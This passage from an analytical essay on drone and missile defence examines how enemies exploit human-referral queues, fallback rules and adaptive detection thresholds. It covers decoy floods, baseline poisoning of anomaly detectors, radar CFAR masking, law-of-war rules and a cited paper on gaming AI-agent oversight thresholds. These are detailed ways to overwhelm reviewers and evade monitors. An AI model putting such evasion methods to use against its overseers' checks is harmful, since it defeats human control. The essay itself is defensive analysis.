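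The attackers in the model also have a limited budget, and sending attacks more often does more harm but costs more. Huang and Zhu describe the rise in cost as exponential, although at a fixed price per attack, doubling the rate should only double the cost. They gave the attacker $270 a day and set the price of a real attack at 4 cents, which would buy 6,750 real attacks. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, the harm kept rising as the attacker shifted more of the budget to feints. When a feint cost half as much, the most harmful mix was about half feints and half real attacks.

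Drones are closer to the case where feints are cheap. At Frontliner's prices, a Gerbera costs between a 17th and a 35th as much as a Shahed. Decoys still make up well under 80% of Russia's large attacks, but Russia also wants to hit targets, which a feint can't do. A defender can try to make feints more expensive by relying on a feature that a foam drone can't imitate cheaply, such as the heat of a larger engine.

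### What each remedy buys

The table shows the usual remedies applied to the post with 50 decoys an hour, assuming that the post divides its airspace into four sectors, that the decoys all come through one of them, and that the 20 ordinary referrals are spread evenly across the four.

| Remedy | Mean wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 315 seconds | Most answers come too late |
| Take the case with the least time left | 315 seconds | Some cases never reach the operator |
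| Group the decoys in fives, at a minute per group | 36 seconds | Each decoy gets 12 seconds of attention |
| Give one answer for all the decoys | 16 seconds | One mistake affects every track |
| Limit each sector to 10 referrals an hour | 20 seconds | 45 tracks in the flooded sector go unreviewed |
| Share operators with a second post | 21 seconds | Both posts depend on the link between them |
| Add a second operator | 11 seconds | Both are idle seven eighths of the time on quiet nights |

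### Grouping cases and answering them together

Software can group referrals that concern the same object, such as a drone that both the radar and a camera have flagged. This has almost no downside. The software can also show similar tracks side by side on one screen, so that the operator judges them faster. An enemy can defeat this by giving every decoy a different speed and echo, much as an attacker can give every balloon around a warhead a different shape. The software then has no similar tracks to group, and the wait goes back to 315 seconds. An enemy who knows that the post groups its tracks can also hide one armed drone among identical decoys, where the operator gives it 12 seconds of attention.

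Waymo's blackout marker goes further, since one decision by staff settles the same question for every car in the region. An officer at the depot could likewise rule that all slow tracks drifting in from the north are balloons. If the officer is wrong 5% of the time, 50 separate answers would contain two or three mistakes on average. A single answer for all 50 has the same average, but it gets either every track right or every track wrong. If the officer answers "engage" for a group that includes a friendly formation, the post could shoot down the whole formation.

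The enemy could respond by sending real balloons until the crew tires of them and dismisses the whole class, then sending an armed drone that flies like a balloon. The defender can limit the damage by making each dismissal expire after a few minutes, or by excluding any track that changes course. Every exclusion sends some tracks back to the operator, which uses up part of the time the dismissal saved.

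### Changing the order

Starting with the case that has the least time left puts the operator's effort where delay matters most, but the software should drop any case that there isn't time to judge. Suppose three drones are 40, 80 and 125 seconds away and each review takes 45 seconds. An operator who starts with the nearest finishes the reviews after 45, 90 and 135 seconds, all too late. If the software drops the first case, the other two answers come after 45 and 90 seconds, both in time. Huang and Zhu's design has a milder form of this safeguard, which reminds the analyst when an alert has become too old to be worth finishing.

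Reordering the queue does not let the operator review more drones. The operator can judge only two in 100 seconds, so an enemy can still fill that time by flying two decoys slightly ahead of an armed drone. The safeguard is also weak against jet-powered drones, which always arrive before the operator can finish. The post would drop every one from the queue, and the fallback would settle each case without a human answer.

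A post can also rank cases by how dangerous they look. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes software that ranks incoming drones for a human operator, who approves or changes the list. The ranking is only as reliable as the features it uses, and an enemy can copy the features that push a drone up the list, as Russia already does to Ukrainian crews by mounting dummy missiles on Shaheds. An enemy can also make an armed drone look unthreatening, so that it stays at the bottom of the list while more alarming tracks keep arriving.

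### Limits on referrals

Limiting referrals from each sensor or sector keeps a flood in one place from delaying reviews everywhere else. If each sector is allowed 10 referrals an hour, the decoys barely affect reviews for the depot's other three sectors. But the flooded sector produces 55 referrals, and the operator sees only 10 of them. If the software chooses the 10 at random, an armed drone has an 18% chance of review. If it takes the first 10 in each hour, the enemy can use up the allowance with decoys in the first few minutes and then send the armed drones. The enemy's best plan is therefore to flood the sector it means to attack.

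The limit also cuts off some ordinary referrals. A sector that averages five an hour will produce more than 10 about once in 70 hours, with no enemy present. Sensors also differ in how often they refer harmless cases. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied a similar arrangement in web security, where a fast model screens requests to websites and passes the doubtful ones to a slower examiner. One model passed on no harmless requests for 11 of the 21 busiest sites, but passed on 88% of the harmless requests for another site, whose visitors' software habitually sent a stray pair of brackets. A single limit for all sensors would be too loose for most of them and would constantly cut off any that refers unusually often.

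A defender also cannot always filter out the flood beforehand. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that harmless requests padded with meaningless text could quickly fill the slower examiner's queue. A rule that refused requests of that length would also have refused 7% of the genuine requests in their data. Plainly hostile inputs are easier to block, so an attacker who wants to exhaust the reviewers does better with harmless but strange ones.

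### Reserve operators

Adding operators is the simplest remedy, and every track still gets a full review. A second operator at the same queue raises the number of decoys needed to overload the post from 60 an hour to 140. This calculation does not include the loss of concentration that may occur when two operators have little to do.

Sharing operators between posts gives most of the benefit of hiring more. If two posts with one operator each share a single queue and the enemy sends 50 decoys an hour at one of them, cases from both wait about 21 seconds on average. Together the operators can handle up to 120 decoys an hour, no more than they could separately, but the enemy can now paralyse both posts by sending all 120 at one. Sharing also depends on a link that the enemy may jam, which would leave each post with only its own operator.

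A reserve who has to be called in helps only against a long flood. Someone who needs five minutes to reach the screen will miss a salvo that arrives within 100 seconds, and an enemy can wear out the people on call by sending a few decoys every night. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer cars available. A post cannot reduce the number of drones flying towards it, so any extra operators have to be at their screens before the raid begins.

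## Choosing what the system does while in doubt

When a referral expires before the operator can judge it, the fallback determines whether the post shoots. An enemy can trigger the fallback by forcing an abstention, so the defender needs one that does the defender little harm when triggered on purpose.

Safety engineers have traditionally designed systems to halt in conditions outside those they validated. Halting keeps a lift's passengers safe, but a gun that halts leaves the people behind it exposed. The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that running in a degraded state is often better than halting, because inaction can itself be a mission failure.

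### Six fallbacks

| Fallback | What an enemy gains by provoking it | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop entirely | Everything the system does, for as long as the doubt lasts | A machine whose own movement is the main danger |
| Hold fire but keep sensing and tracking | Time | A loitering munition near civilians |
| Reposition | Distance from whatever it wants to protect | An aircraft with fuel to spare |
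| Narrow the set of permitted targets | Safety for the targets left out | A munition over an area with few civilians |
| Use a cheaper or reversible response | Disruption to the defender's own drones and radios | A depot with friendly drones nearby |
| Continue unless an operator objects | Wasted ammunition and shots at harmless objects | A ship's last-ditch defence |

A system that stops entirely when in doubt loses abilities that the doubt doesn't affect. Suppose the depot's radar drops a doubtful track while the operator decides, and then needs 20 seconds to find the drone again. If the operator answers after 45 seconds, the weapon has 35 seconds left to act instead of 55. Continuing to track the drone would save those 20 seconds and harm nobody.

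Holding fire suits a munition near civilians because its target will often still be there later. If the munition can circle for 40 minutes, an enemy protecting a gun from it must keep the smoke up for 40 minutes, or for 80 if a second munition takes over. An unarmed sensor should keep reporting and mark doubtful tracks as unknown. If it hid them, an enemy could go unreported just by looking unusual.

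Moving helps when the doubt depends on the angle of view, since a munition a kilometre to the side may see behind a smokescreen. But an enemy who learns how the munition moves can steer it, for example by laying smoke on one road to draw it away from a column on another. A munition in doubt could instead narrow its targets, leaving vehicles alone but still attacking any radar transmitting on a military frequency. The enemy's vehicles are then safe, but the enemy can protect its radar only by switching it off, which also helps the munition's side.

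Adding a response less harmful than shooting, such as jamming, changes the cost rule. Suppose jamming a harmless drone costs 5, compared with 100 for shooting it down, because a friendly drone that loses its link usually lands or flies home. Suppose too that jamming stops half of the hostile drones and that a missed attack still costs 50. Jamming a track with probability *p* of being hostile then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 5 + *p* × 25, or 5 + 20*p*. When a referral costs 2, the system should still refer every doubtful track to the operator. When a flood has raised that cost to 20, a system that cannot jam dismisses ten tracks at *p* = 0.3, which costs 150 and lets three hostile drones through. Jamming all ten costs 110 and lets one or two through.

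Jamming also makes the decoy that scores 0.67 less effective. If the software cannot jam, it refers such a decoy to an operator whenever a referral costs less than 33. If it can, it jams the decoy once a referral costs more than about 18, which shortens the operator's queue. The enemy still benefits because jamming may disrupt the post's own radios and reveal the jammer's position. The calculation also assumes that jamming works half the time, which is optimistic against drones with good antennas or on-board guidance.

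Under the last fallback, the system fires unless someone stops it, instead of firing only with approval. A flood of decoys then triggers fire instead of preventing it. With 50 decoys an hour, three quarters of the referrals at the depot wait too long for an answer. A post that needs approval leaves those tracks alone, including any armed drones, while one that fires unless vetoed shoots at them, hitting out at about 38 decoys and 15 of the 20 ordinary tracks every hour. Most of the 15 would be birds, but some could be friendly drones or light aircraft. In 2003, American Patriot batteries running largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

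A veto is also a weak form of human control when time is short. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued in April 2026 that rushed supervision turns into rubber-stamping, and asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems. An operator who needs 45 seconds to judge a track could stop only an obvious mistake in five.

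### Losing only the permissions whose evidence has failed

A system can have more than one fallback. Writing for the Modern War Institute in August 2026, Oktenli proposed that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. Before the mission, its designers would plan a "degraded-mode floor", a useful minimum that it can still perform. They would also list the conditions for each kind of action, such as a working sensor, a recent position fix or an operator on the link, so that lawyers and commanders could review them before anyone used the weapon.

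For an invented munition, such a plan might look like this:

| Permission | Evidence it needs | How an enemy could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | Its own motion sensors and clock | Damage the munition |
| Keep a track | Camera or radio receiver | Defeat both |
| Relay data | Radio link | Jam the link |
| Attack a transmitting radar | Radio receiver, and a position inside the approved area | Switch off the radar, or degrade the munition's navigation |
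| Attack a vehicle | Camera, position and a fresh answer from the operator | Defeat any one of them |

Smoke removes only the last permission, the one to attack. The munition can still follow the radio signals of the unit under the smoke and pass on their location, so the smoke protects the enemy's vehicles from attack but not from observation. If the plan had stopped the munition at the first sign of trouble, the smoke would have protected them from both.

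The plan's weak points are the permissions that require several conditions at once. Suppose an action draws on three sources, and interference blocks each one 30% of the time. Suppose also that each working source wrongly confirms a harmless object 10% of the time, and that all these failures are independent.

| Rule | Action stays available under interference | Harmless object wrongly confirmed when all sources work |
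|---|---|---|
| All three must confirm | 34% | 0.1% |
| Any two must confirm | 78% | 2.8% |
| Any one must confirm | 97% | 27% |

Requiring all three sources makes the system hardest to fool but easiest to paralyse. Requiring any two reduces protection against mistakes but more than doubles availability. One smokescreen can block two cameras at once, so the defender gains most from independent sources that an enemy needs different equipment to block, such as a camera and a radio receiver.

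Oktenli's own software model does not go as far as the proposal. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026) combines four inputs (the operator's quality, confidence in the context, the threat in the environment and trust in the sensors) into one number between 0 and 1, which it maps to one of five levels of authority. With a single number, a machine loses permissions in a fixed order, whichever source has failed. A munition without a camera and a munition without a radio receiver could end up at the same level, although the first can still recognise a radar and the second a tank. The model has run only in simulation, and its report leaves hardware tests for later.

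Partial loss also makes the weapon harder to supervise, because the operator must know which of several states it is in. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-linked centre on air power, warns that automation can compensate for its problems until it crosses a limit and fails without notice. It recommends showing supervisors when the system is compensating and training them to read the display. An operator who does not know that a munition has lost its permission to attack vehicles may not send another weapon in its place, which gives the enemy a larger gap than the smoke alone would have created.

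### The sanctuary argument

Several military writers argue that this kind of restraint loses wars. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the retired American general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, predicts that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They reason that no commander in Ukraine can count on a continuous link, so only formations that act on instructions loaded in advance can keep attacking when jamming cuts communications across a whole sector.

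The argument about sanctuary is that if a weapon stops whenever an enemy jams it, the enemy can choose where it stops and will put its artillery and headquarters there. The artillery keeps firing, and the people it kills are not counted among the weapon's mistakes. If the enemy's own weapons keep working when jammed, the cautious side also takes losses it cannot inflict in return. A commander who gives the weapon more authority to fire accepts some wrong shots but removes the enemy's reason to jam.

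In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023), T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that each side in Ukraine answers the other's jamming with more autonomy, and that this leads logically to drones that need neither a pilot's radio link nor satellite guidance. Hammes also considers fielding such weapons a moral duty, because sending citizens to war without the weapons to win is hard to defend. CSIS adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement by the autonomous systems it already fields.

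According to SecurityWeek, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, raised similar scenarios, including a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, while negotiating with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic offered an exception for each. Michael objected that nobody could predict every use for the next 20 years, and the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful use". Anthropic resisted, arguing that today's leading systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms.

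Michael's objection applies to any list of permissions written in advance, because the list may omit the situation that matters most. The objection is weaker for a single weapon, because a commander can revise the list before each mission. Another article for the Modern War Institute argues that limits speed up fielding, since commanders will not trust a system in a fight if they cannot limit what it may do.

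### Testing the argument on attack and defence

Oktenli's reply, that full authority on degraded evidence "converts uncertainty into permission", answers only part of the case, because Petraeus, Flanagan and Hammes write mainly about the broken link. A munition that loses its link but has a clear view of a tank may have as much evidence about its target as it had a minute earlier. Smoke and decoys damage the evidence itself. A commander could therefore, without contradiction, let a munition attack a clearly visible tank without a link and forbid it to attack a shape in the smoke.

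Advocates of autonomy accept such limits. Hammes thinks it was right to refuse autonomous weapons in the long American campaigns against individuals, when analysts had days or weeks to study each target. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest that a commander might let machines attack armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. An enemy who jams the link would then gain a sanctuary around each of those buildings and nowhere else. In a 10 km by 10 km area of countryside with 20 such buildings spaced well apart, these 500-metre circles cover 16% of the ground. In a city with a school in the middle of every square kilometre, they cover 79%. The compromise works much better for tank battles in open country than for fighting in towns.

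Comparing the losses from each kind of error separates attack from defence more sharply. When nobody can answer a referral, the system has to engage or dismiss. Engaging is better if *p*, the probability that the object is hostile, exceeds *E*/(*E* + *M*), where *E* is the loss from hitting a harmless object and *M* the loss from missing a hostile one. For an attacking munition near civilians, *E* might be 100 and *M* only 5, because someone can usually attack the target later. The munition should then fire only if *p* exceeds 0.95. For a ship under missile attack, *M* might be 200 and, on an empty sea, *E* might be 1 for the wasted ammunition, which gives a cut-off of 0.005. If a friendly helicopter might be near the ship, *E* rises to 100 and the cut-off to 0.33.

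In these terms, the sanctuary argument is that *M* = 5 is too low for the munition, because artillery that survives goes on to kill people. That is a fair point, but if a commander sets *M* at 100, the cut-off becomes 0.5. The munition may then attack something that is as likely to be a family car as an army lorry, which is the uncertainty Oktenli warns about. A commander can address the danger from surviving artillery in other ways, such as sending a second munition, without accepting so many wrong strikes.

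Defence against missiles and drones is different because an operator may not have time to respond. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and comes into view at 10 km arrives in 33 seconds, so an operator who needs 45 seconds is too late. Its speed, height and course remain good evidence even when the classifier cannot identify its type. Under Oktenli's own principle, the ship's gun keeps its permission to fire because the evidence for firing has not failed, so the two camps agree about what the gun should do.

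Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, want strict human control over most autonomous weapons, partly because altered images can cause machines to make mistakes that a person would not. But they note that purely defensive systems against objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome or the American Phalanx gun, are not considered problematic, because they react faster than people and protect inhabited areas. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* goes further and argues that requiring approval for every intercept in a saturation attack can lead to more civilian and military deaths than supervised autonomy. However, a Phalanx gun holds only enough rounds for roughly 20 seconds of continuous fire, so an enemy who cannot make it hesitate can try to make it waste them on decoys.

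### What the law allows

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 50 requires anyone in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

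The treaty does not say how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain declared on ratifying it in 1998 that the rule for persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander's assessment, and that the rule does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these texts would support a cut-off of 0.5 for firing on people. The abstention threshold for attacks on people is therefore partly set by law, and a commander may not relax it just because an enemy exploits it.

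The presumption matters much less at the depot. If the only question is whether a drone holds a warhead or foam, it is enemy military equipment either way, and nobody is aboard. Doubt matters when the track could be a crewed aircraft or a civilian drone. None of these rules requires anyone to fire, so abstaining, however often an enemy provokes it, does not breach an attacker's duties to a possible target.

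Much of the provocation is also lawful. Article 37 of the protocol permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so a foam drone that imitates a Shahed is a permitted ruse. The article forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting the belief that the law protects you, as when soldiers pose as civilians to get close and open fire.

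Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks how these rules apply when the enemy deceives a machine. Suppose soldiers wear a pattern that makes a classifier label them as civilians. If the rule covers machines acting for a commander, this looks like perfidy. Kwik prefers to read the rule as covering only the deception of humans, since a machine merely executes its programming and cannot be fooled. On that reading, the case for perfidy is stronger if the false label leads an operator to cancel the strike. Referring such cases to people may therefore give a defender better grounds to call the trick unlawful than letting the weapon hold fire by itself, although the target is lost either way.

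In another of Kwik's examples, the enemy directly forces a weapon to abstain. The weapon cancels attacks when it detects too many civilians near the target, and the enemy makes it detect dozens who do not exist. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because the enemy has put no real civilian in danger, but accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either way. If the tactic is lawful, the law does not stop enemies from exploiting a feature that protects civilians, and the remedy has to be technical, such as checking the count with a second sensor.

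Kwik also proposes that a person who uses a countermeasure takes on the duties of an attacker if violent harm is reasonably foreseeable. Making a weapon fire less will usually not meet that test, although on a broad reading a severe enough loss of military capacity could count as an attack. But if a munition's fallback is to dive into the ground when it loses its link, and an enemy who knows this jams it above a crowded market, harm to civilians is foreseeable. Under Kwik's test, the enemy would then have to take the precautions that the law requires of attackers. William Boothby, a legal scholar whom Kwik discusses, would more readily treat the jamming as a "parry", which turns the violence aside without making the enemy responsible for where it lands.

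The munition's owner still has duties in either case. Kwik notes that an enemy's breach does not release the other side from its obligations, which include monitoring its systems and stepping in when interference endangers civilians. A commander who learns that the enemy has abused an ambulance registry may require a second source before trusting it, but may not tell the weapon to stop treating ambulances as protected. A fallback that drops explosives on whatever lies below is also hard to defend when the owner could have chosen a return flight or a designated empty area.

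### Where a defender can lower caution

The ship's gun is the easiest case because a wrong shot over an empty sea hits only hardware, a late shot is useless, and the interference does not hide the target's speed and course. The crew can let the gun fire unless they object, then go back to requiring their approval for each shot when a helicopter takes off.

The depot can create some of the same conditions. If its commander keeps friendly drones and light aircraft away during a raid, a wrong shot costs only an interceptor. If an interceptor costs $2,500 and a hit on the depot costs $100,000, it is worth firing when the operator hasn't answered a referral and the track is more than 2.4% likely to be an armed drone, as long as the interceptors last. If a medical helicopter has to land, the commander can open one corridor where the post still needs approval to fire. An enemy will try to fly up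 that corridor, so the operator should give it priority.

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes a general version of this in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and set a temporary ceiling on autonomy for each. A weapon could have full authority in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, and much less in one with a hospital. It would carry the map and a clock, so jamming the link could not change its instructions, and it would drop to its most restrictive mode when the time ran out. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends comparable limits on targets, duration and area, as Amoroso and colleagues report, but would ban outright any autonomous weapons that target people.

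An enemy can also exploit Carey's map by jamming satellite signals. Without them, a weapon's position error gradually grows, and Carey would not certify the weapon for autonomous use in a cell that needs more precision than it has. If the error grows by 30 metres a minute and a cell tolerates 300 metres, the weapon keeps full authority for ten minutes after jamming begins, so an enemy can protect the cell by starting to jam when the weapon is 11 minutes away. The map can also go out of date. A cell that was empty at dawn may have refugees in it by noon, and a weapon out of contact cannot receive an updated map.

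Near civilians, a defender should keep the threshold for attacking where it is and make the doubt harder for an enemy to maintain. A munition that circles for longer, or carries a radio receiver as well as a camera, forces the enemy to keep several kinds of interference running at once. The weapon also needs a rule for when it regains its permissions after interference stops, because an enemy could otherwise switch them on and off with short bursts of jamming.

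## Thresholds that adapt, and how they are gamed

An adaptive threshold is one that a system or its operators adjust in response to recent inputs. Defenders let software adjust it because conditions can change faster than a commander can reset it by hand. But the enemy supplies some of those inputs and can use them to move the threshold too.

### Why defenders move the threshold

A radar reports an echo when its strength exceeds a threshold, which engineers set high enough that background noise rarely crosses it. *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR)*, a set of lecture slides by Levanon at Tel Aviv University, starts with a fixed threshold that noise alone crosses once in 100,000 checks. If the noise doubles in amplitude, it crosses the same threshold 5.6% of the time. A radar that checks 10,000 positions per sweep would go from one false alarm every ten sweeps to about 560 in each sweep. No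 crew could work with that many, so the threshold has to rise with the noise.

Workload is another reason. A referral costs more when operators are busy, and under the cost rule the post should then refer fewer cases.

The damage an attack can do may also change over the day. Ghafouri and colleagues compared their best fixed threshold for the water network with one that changed by the hour. The fixed threshold took six hours to detect an attack, and the total loss was 181.86 units. The changing threshold allowed a 23-hour delay early in the day, when demand was low, then one hour around midday and three hours for the rest of the day. The total loss fell to 138.88 units, even with a penalty of 10 units for each change. When the penalty was 45 units or more, a fixed threshold did just as well.

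Ghafouri and colleagues call this threshold adaptive, but it changes on a schedule and ignores recent alarms. An attacker who knows the schedule can choose when to strike but can't change the threshold. The attacks below all work on thresholds that respond to recent sensor readings.

### Flood, then strike

Suppose the software at the depot sets *r*, the penalty for a referral, based on the length of the queue. On a quiet night *r* is 2, and the post dismisses only tracks that score below 0.04. Once eight cases are waiting, *r* rises to 20 and the post dismisses every track that scores below 0.4.

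The enemy sends ten decoys into radar range at once. The operator examines one while nine wait, so the software raises the cut-off score for referring contacts to the operator. A few seconds later an armed drone arrives and scores 0.3. The software dismisses it, though a minute earlier it would have referred the drone to the operator.

The attack works even if the cut-off stays high only briefly. The armed drone arrives after 100 seconds, and the operator needs 90 seconds to bring the queue back below eight. If the software then scores the drone again and refers it to the operator, who has about 15 seconds left, that is a third of the time a decision takes. At the lowest published price for a Gerbera, the ten decoys cost $20,000.

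Ten decoys would also delay the operator if the threshold had stayed at 0.04, but the armed drone would at least join the queue. Software that sorts cases by urgency might show it to the operator in time, and if nobody answered, the system would apply its fallback, which might be to jam the drone. Neither safeguard applies to a drone the system has dismissed.

The software reaches this result by following the cost rule correctly. The rule treats the drone like an ordinary track that scores 0.3, although the enemy deliberately produced both the score and the queue.

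Narrowing the band might not shorten the queue, because decoys that score 0.67 stay in the band until it closes. If the software keeps raising *r* while the queue stays long, it will first stop referring ordinary doubtful tracks and eventually refer nothing, so the post fires with no human review. Choosing the cut-off at random doesn't help if the queue's length shifts the whole range that the software draws from.

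*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, identifies the same weakness in designs that let an agent recover from a violation by loosening its own threshold, because an adversary can cause violations on purpose to loosen it further. The paper allows a threshold to loosen only when a person approves the change or a learning process makes it slowly from accumulated evidence. A single failure stops the agent and alerts a person. That suits software that can wait, but at the depot the enemy wants the system to stop.

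People make the same adjustment by hand, and sometimes turn the detector off altogether. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, note that an attacker can bring this about by sending enough nonsense data to cause too many false alarms.

### Dragging the baseline

Their own study covers a slower attack on detectors that learn what normal inputs look like. The detector treats each input as a point, uses the average of past points as the centre of normal behaviour, and flags anything more than a set distance, the radius, from that centre. Because normal behaviour changes, the detector updates the average with every input it accepts.

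An attacker can send inputs that lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the attack they eventually want to make. The detector accepts each one and shifts its centre slightly in that direction. The boundary moves with the centre, so the next input can lie a little further out. Eventually the real attack falls inside the boundary.

How long this takes depends on the detector's memory. Suppose the average starts with 100 inputs, the attacker supplies every new one, and the real attack lies six radii from the centre, so the centre must move five radii. If the detector always gives a new input one hundredth of the weight, each input moves the centre by a hundredth of a radius, and the attacker needs 500. If the detector never forgets, each input counts for less than the one before, and the attacker needs about 14,700. A detector that never forgets is much safer, but it adjusts more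 and more slowly to genuine changes, which are the reason it adapts.

Kloft and Laskov tested the attack on real web traffic and 20 published exploits. When the attacker supplied all the new data, the number of points they had to replace was at most 35% of the number the detector started with. An attacker who shared the traffic with ordinary users had to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of it, depending on the exploit. These shares come from a formula. A simulation of the exploit with the 15.2% limit supported the formula, as the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

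They consider this a serious obstacle on a busy website, where even 5% of the traffic would be expensive to generate. A drone-defence post is much quieter, and if it sees 400 tracks an hour, 70 extra tracks would make up 15% of the total. Percentages measured on web requests won't carry over exactly to radar tracks, but an enemy can probably shift the baseline of a quiet sensor more cheaply than that of a busy one.

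*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found limits to gradual poisoning. It tested a detector for industrial equipment built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal signals, so that a signal it reproduces badly counts as abnormal. The experiments fed the network signals that moved step by step from a normal wave to a distorted one. The attack succeeded for small distortions at the bottom of the wave. Larger ones always set off an alert, either on the poisoned signals or on a clean sample kept for checking, and no significant distortion at the top of the wave succeeded.

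The clean sample is useful because a baseline that has moved far enough to accept an attack may start to reject ordinary inputs. Kloft and Laskov use this effect as a safeguard. Their detector normally flagged 0.1% of innocent requests, and they suggest stopping updates if that share passes 0.5%. They also suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the share reliably.

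### Drift that passes every check

An attacker can also shift the baseline of the engine monitor that referred 96.1% of queries under a forced-abstention attack. The monitor compares each estimate of an engine's remaining life with the last 30 estimates it accepted. In a test by Arunkumar and colleagues, an attacker lowered the estimates in steps small enough to pass. The monitor added each accepted value to its history, so the attacker's changes also shifted the baseline for later estimates.

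The attacker caused false alarms, meaning orders for immediate maintenance, on 63.8% of healthy windows. A window is 30 cycles of sensor data, and a healthy one comes from an engine with more than 60 cycles left. An attacker who altered only one window, against a clean history, could cause false alarms on 4.6%. Shorter histories were easier to shift, and the attacker's false alarm rate rose from 63.8% to 84.8% with a history of 10 estimates and 86.8% with a history of 5. The monitor never referred an attacked engine to a planner before the first wrong order.

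The 63.8% figure is an upper limit because the attacker is idealised. It could place the estimate anywhere the permitted alteration might move it, and it could replan at every window. The moving history still helped somewhat, because the same attacker succeeded on every healthy window against a monitor that checked only a fixed physical range.

Making the monitor stricter helped little. In the version with five estimates, cutting the tolerance for sudden drops from 18.2 cycles to 10.8 reduced the attacker's success from 86.8% to 77.5%. It also raised the share of undisturbed windows sent to a planner from 3.0% to 16.5%. The tolerance limits the size of each step, but this attacker can take as many steps as it needs. Once false values fill the 30-estimate history, an engine at 125 cycles can reach a false alarm in as few as four windows.

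A fixed baseline can miss slow drift too. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, trained four simulated robots to move and gave each a model that predicted its next sensor readings. Detectors raised an alarm when the prediction errors rose above the level measured during 300 undisturbed steps. Hong then added a slowly growing error to the robots' velocity readings. The detectors almost never raised an alarm below a certain rate of drift, but almost always did just above it.

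The one-legged robot failed differently. At one intermediate rate of drift, it fell over after an average of 25 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data to detect the change. An enemy whose interference works that quickly does not need to shift the detectors' baseline gradually.

An error that rose and fell in a regular wave never set off an alarm. This may be partly because the waves were smaller, since the steady drift grew for 700 steps and ended up 700 times as large as the peak of a wave with the same setting. But Hong also tested waves far stronger than the normal noise, and the detectors missed those too.

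### A radar that sets its own threshold

Many radars use a baseline with almost no memory. A constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector divides the radar's view into cells and tests them one at a time. The common cell-averaging version sets the threshold by multiplying the average signal strength in nearby cells by a fixed factor. It skips the cells right next to the one under test, because a large target may spill into them and raise its own threshold.

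*Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the factor as

*M* × (*P*^(−1/*M*) − 1),

where *M* is the number of neighbouring cells and *P* is the chosen probability of a false alarm. For 16 cells and a probability of one in a million, it is 21.9. If the average noise in each cell is 1, the threshold is 21.9. If rain doubles the noise everywhere, the threshold doubles too and false alarms stay rare.

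If the enemy creates a false return 30 times as strong as the noise in one of the 16 cells, their total rises from 16 to 46, so the average rises to 2.9 and the threshold to 63. The threshold has then risen by 4.6 decibels, where each 3 decibels is about a doubling. A steady echo 40 times as strong as the noise would have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one.

Real echoes fluctuate, so a more realistic measure is how often the radar detects a target. By the same formulas, a fluctuating echo that averages 30 times the noise crosses the threshold half the time without interference and about 13% of the time with the false return.

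To get back to one half, the echo would have to be three times as strong. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a drone that the radar could have picked up at 5 km has to come within about 3.8 km. If the drone flies at 50 metres a second, the post loses 24 of its 100 seconds of warning. The classifier doesn't score the drone during that time, so it neither abstains nor makes a referral, and the operator gets no sign that a track is missing.

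### Ranking the cells

The usual answer is an ordered-statistic detector, which ranks the neighbouring cells by strength and uses one of them, say the tenth of 16, as its noise estimate. A single strong false return takes the top rank, so its strength hardly affects the estimate. In *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, Weinberg (2017) found in simulations with 32 cells that strong interference could seriously degrade cell averaging, while the ordered-statistic detector lost less.

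Levanon (1988), in *Detection Loss Due to Interfering Targets in Ordered Statistics CFAR*, calculated how much sensitivity the protection loses. With no interference, the ordered-statistic detector needs an echo 1.38 decibels (37%) stronger to detect a target half the time. For the drone at the depot, this shortens the detection distance from 5 km to about 4.6 km, which gives the post 8 seconds less warning of every drone, even on nights with no interference. One strong false return adds only 0.48 decibels to the required echo strength, and six add 4.51.

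The table gives the average echo strength, as a multiple of the noise, that each detector needs to find a target half the time. The figures for cell averaging assume that each false return is 30 times as strong as the noise.

| False returns among the 16 cells | Cell averaging | Tenth-ranked cell |
|---|---|---|
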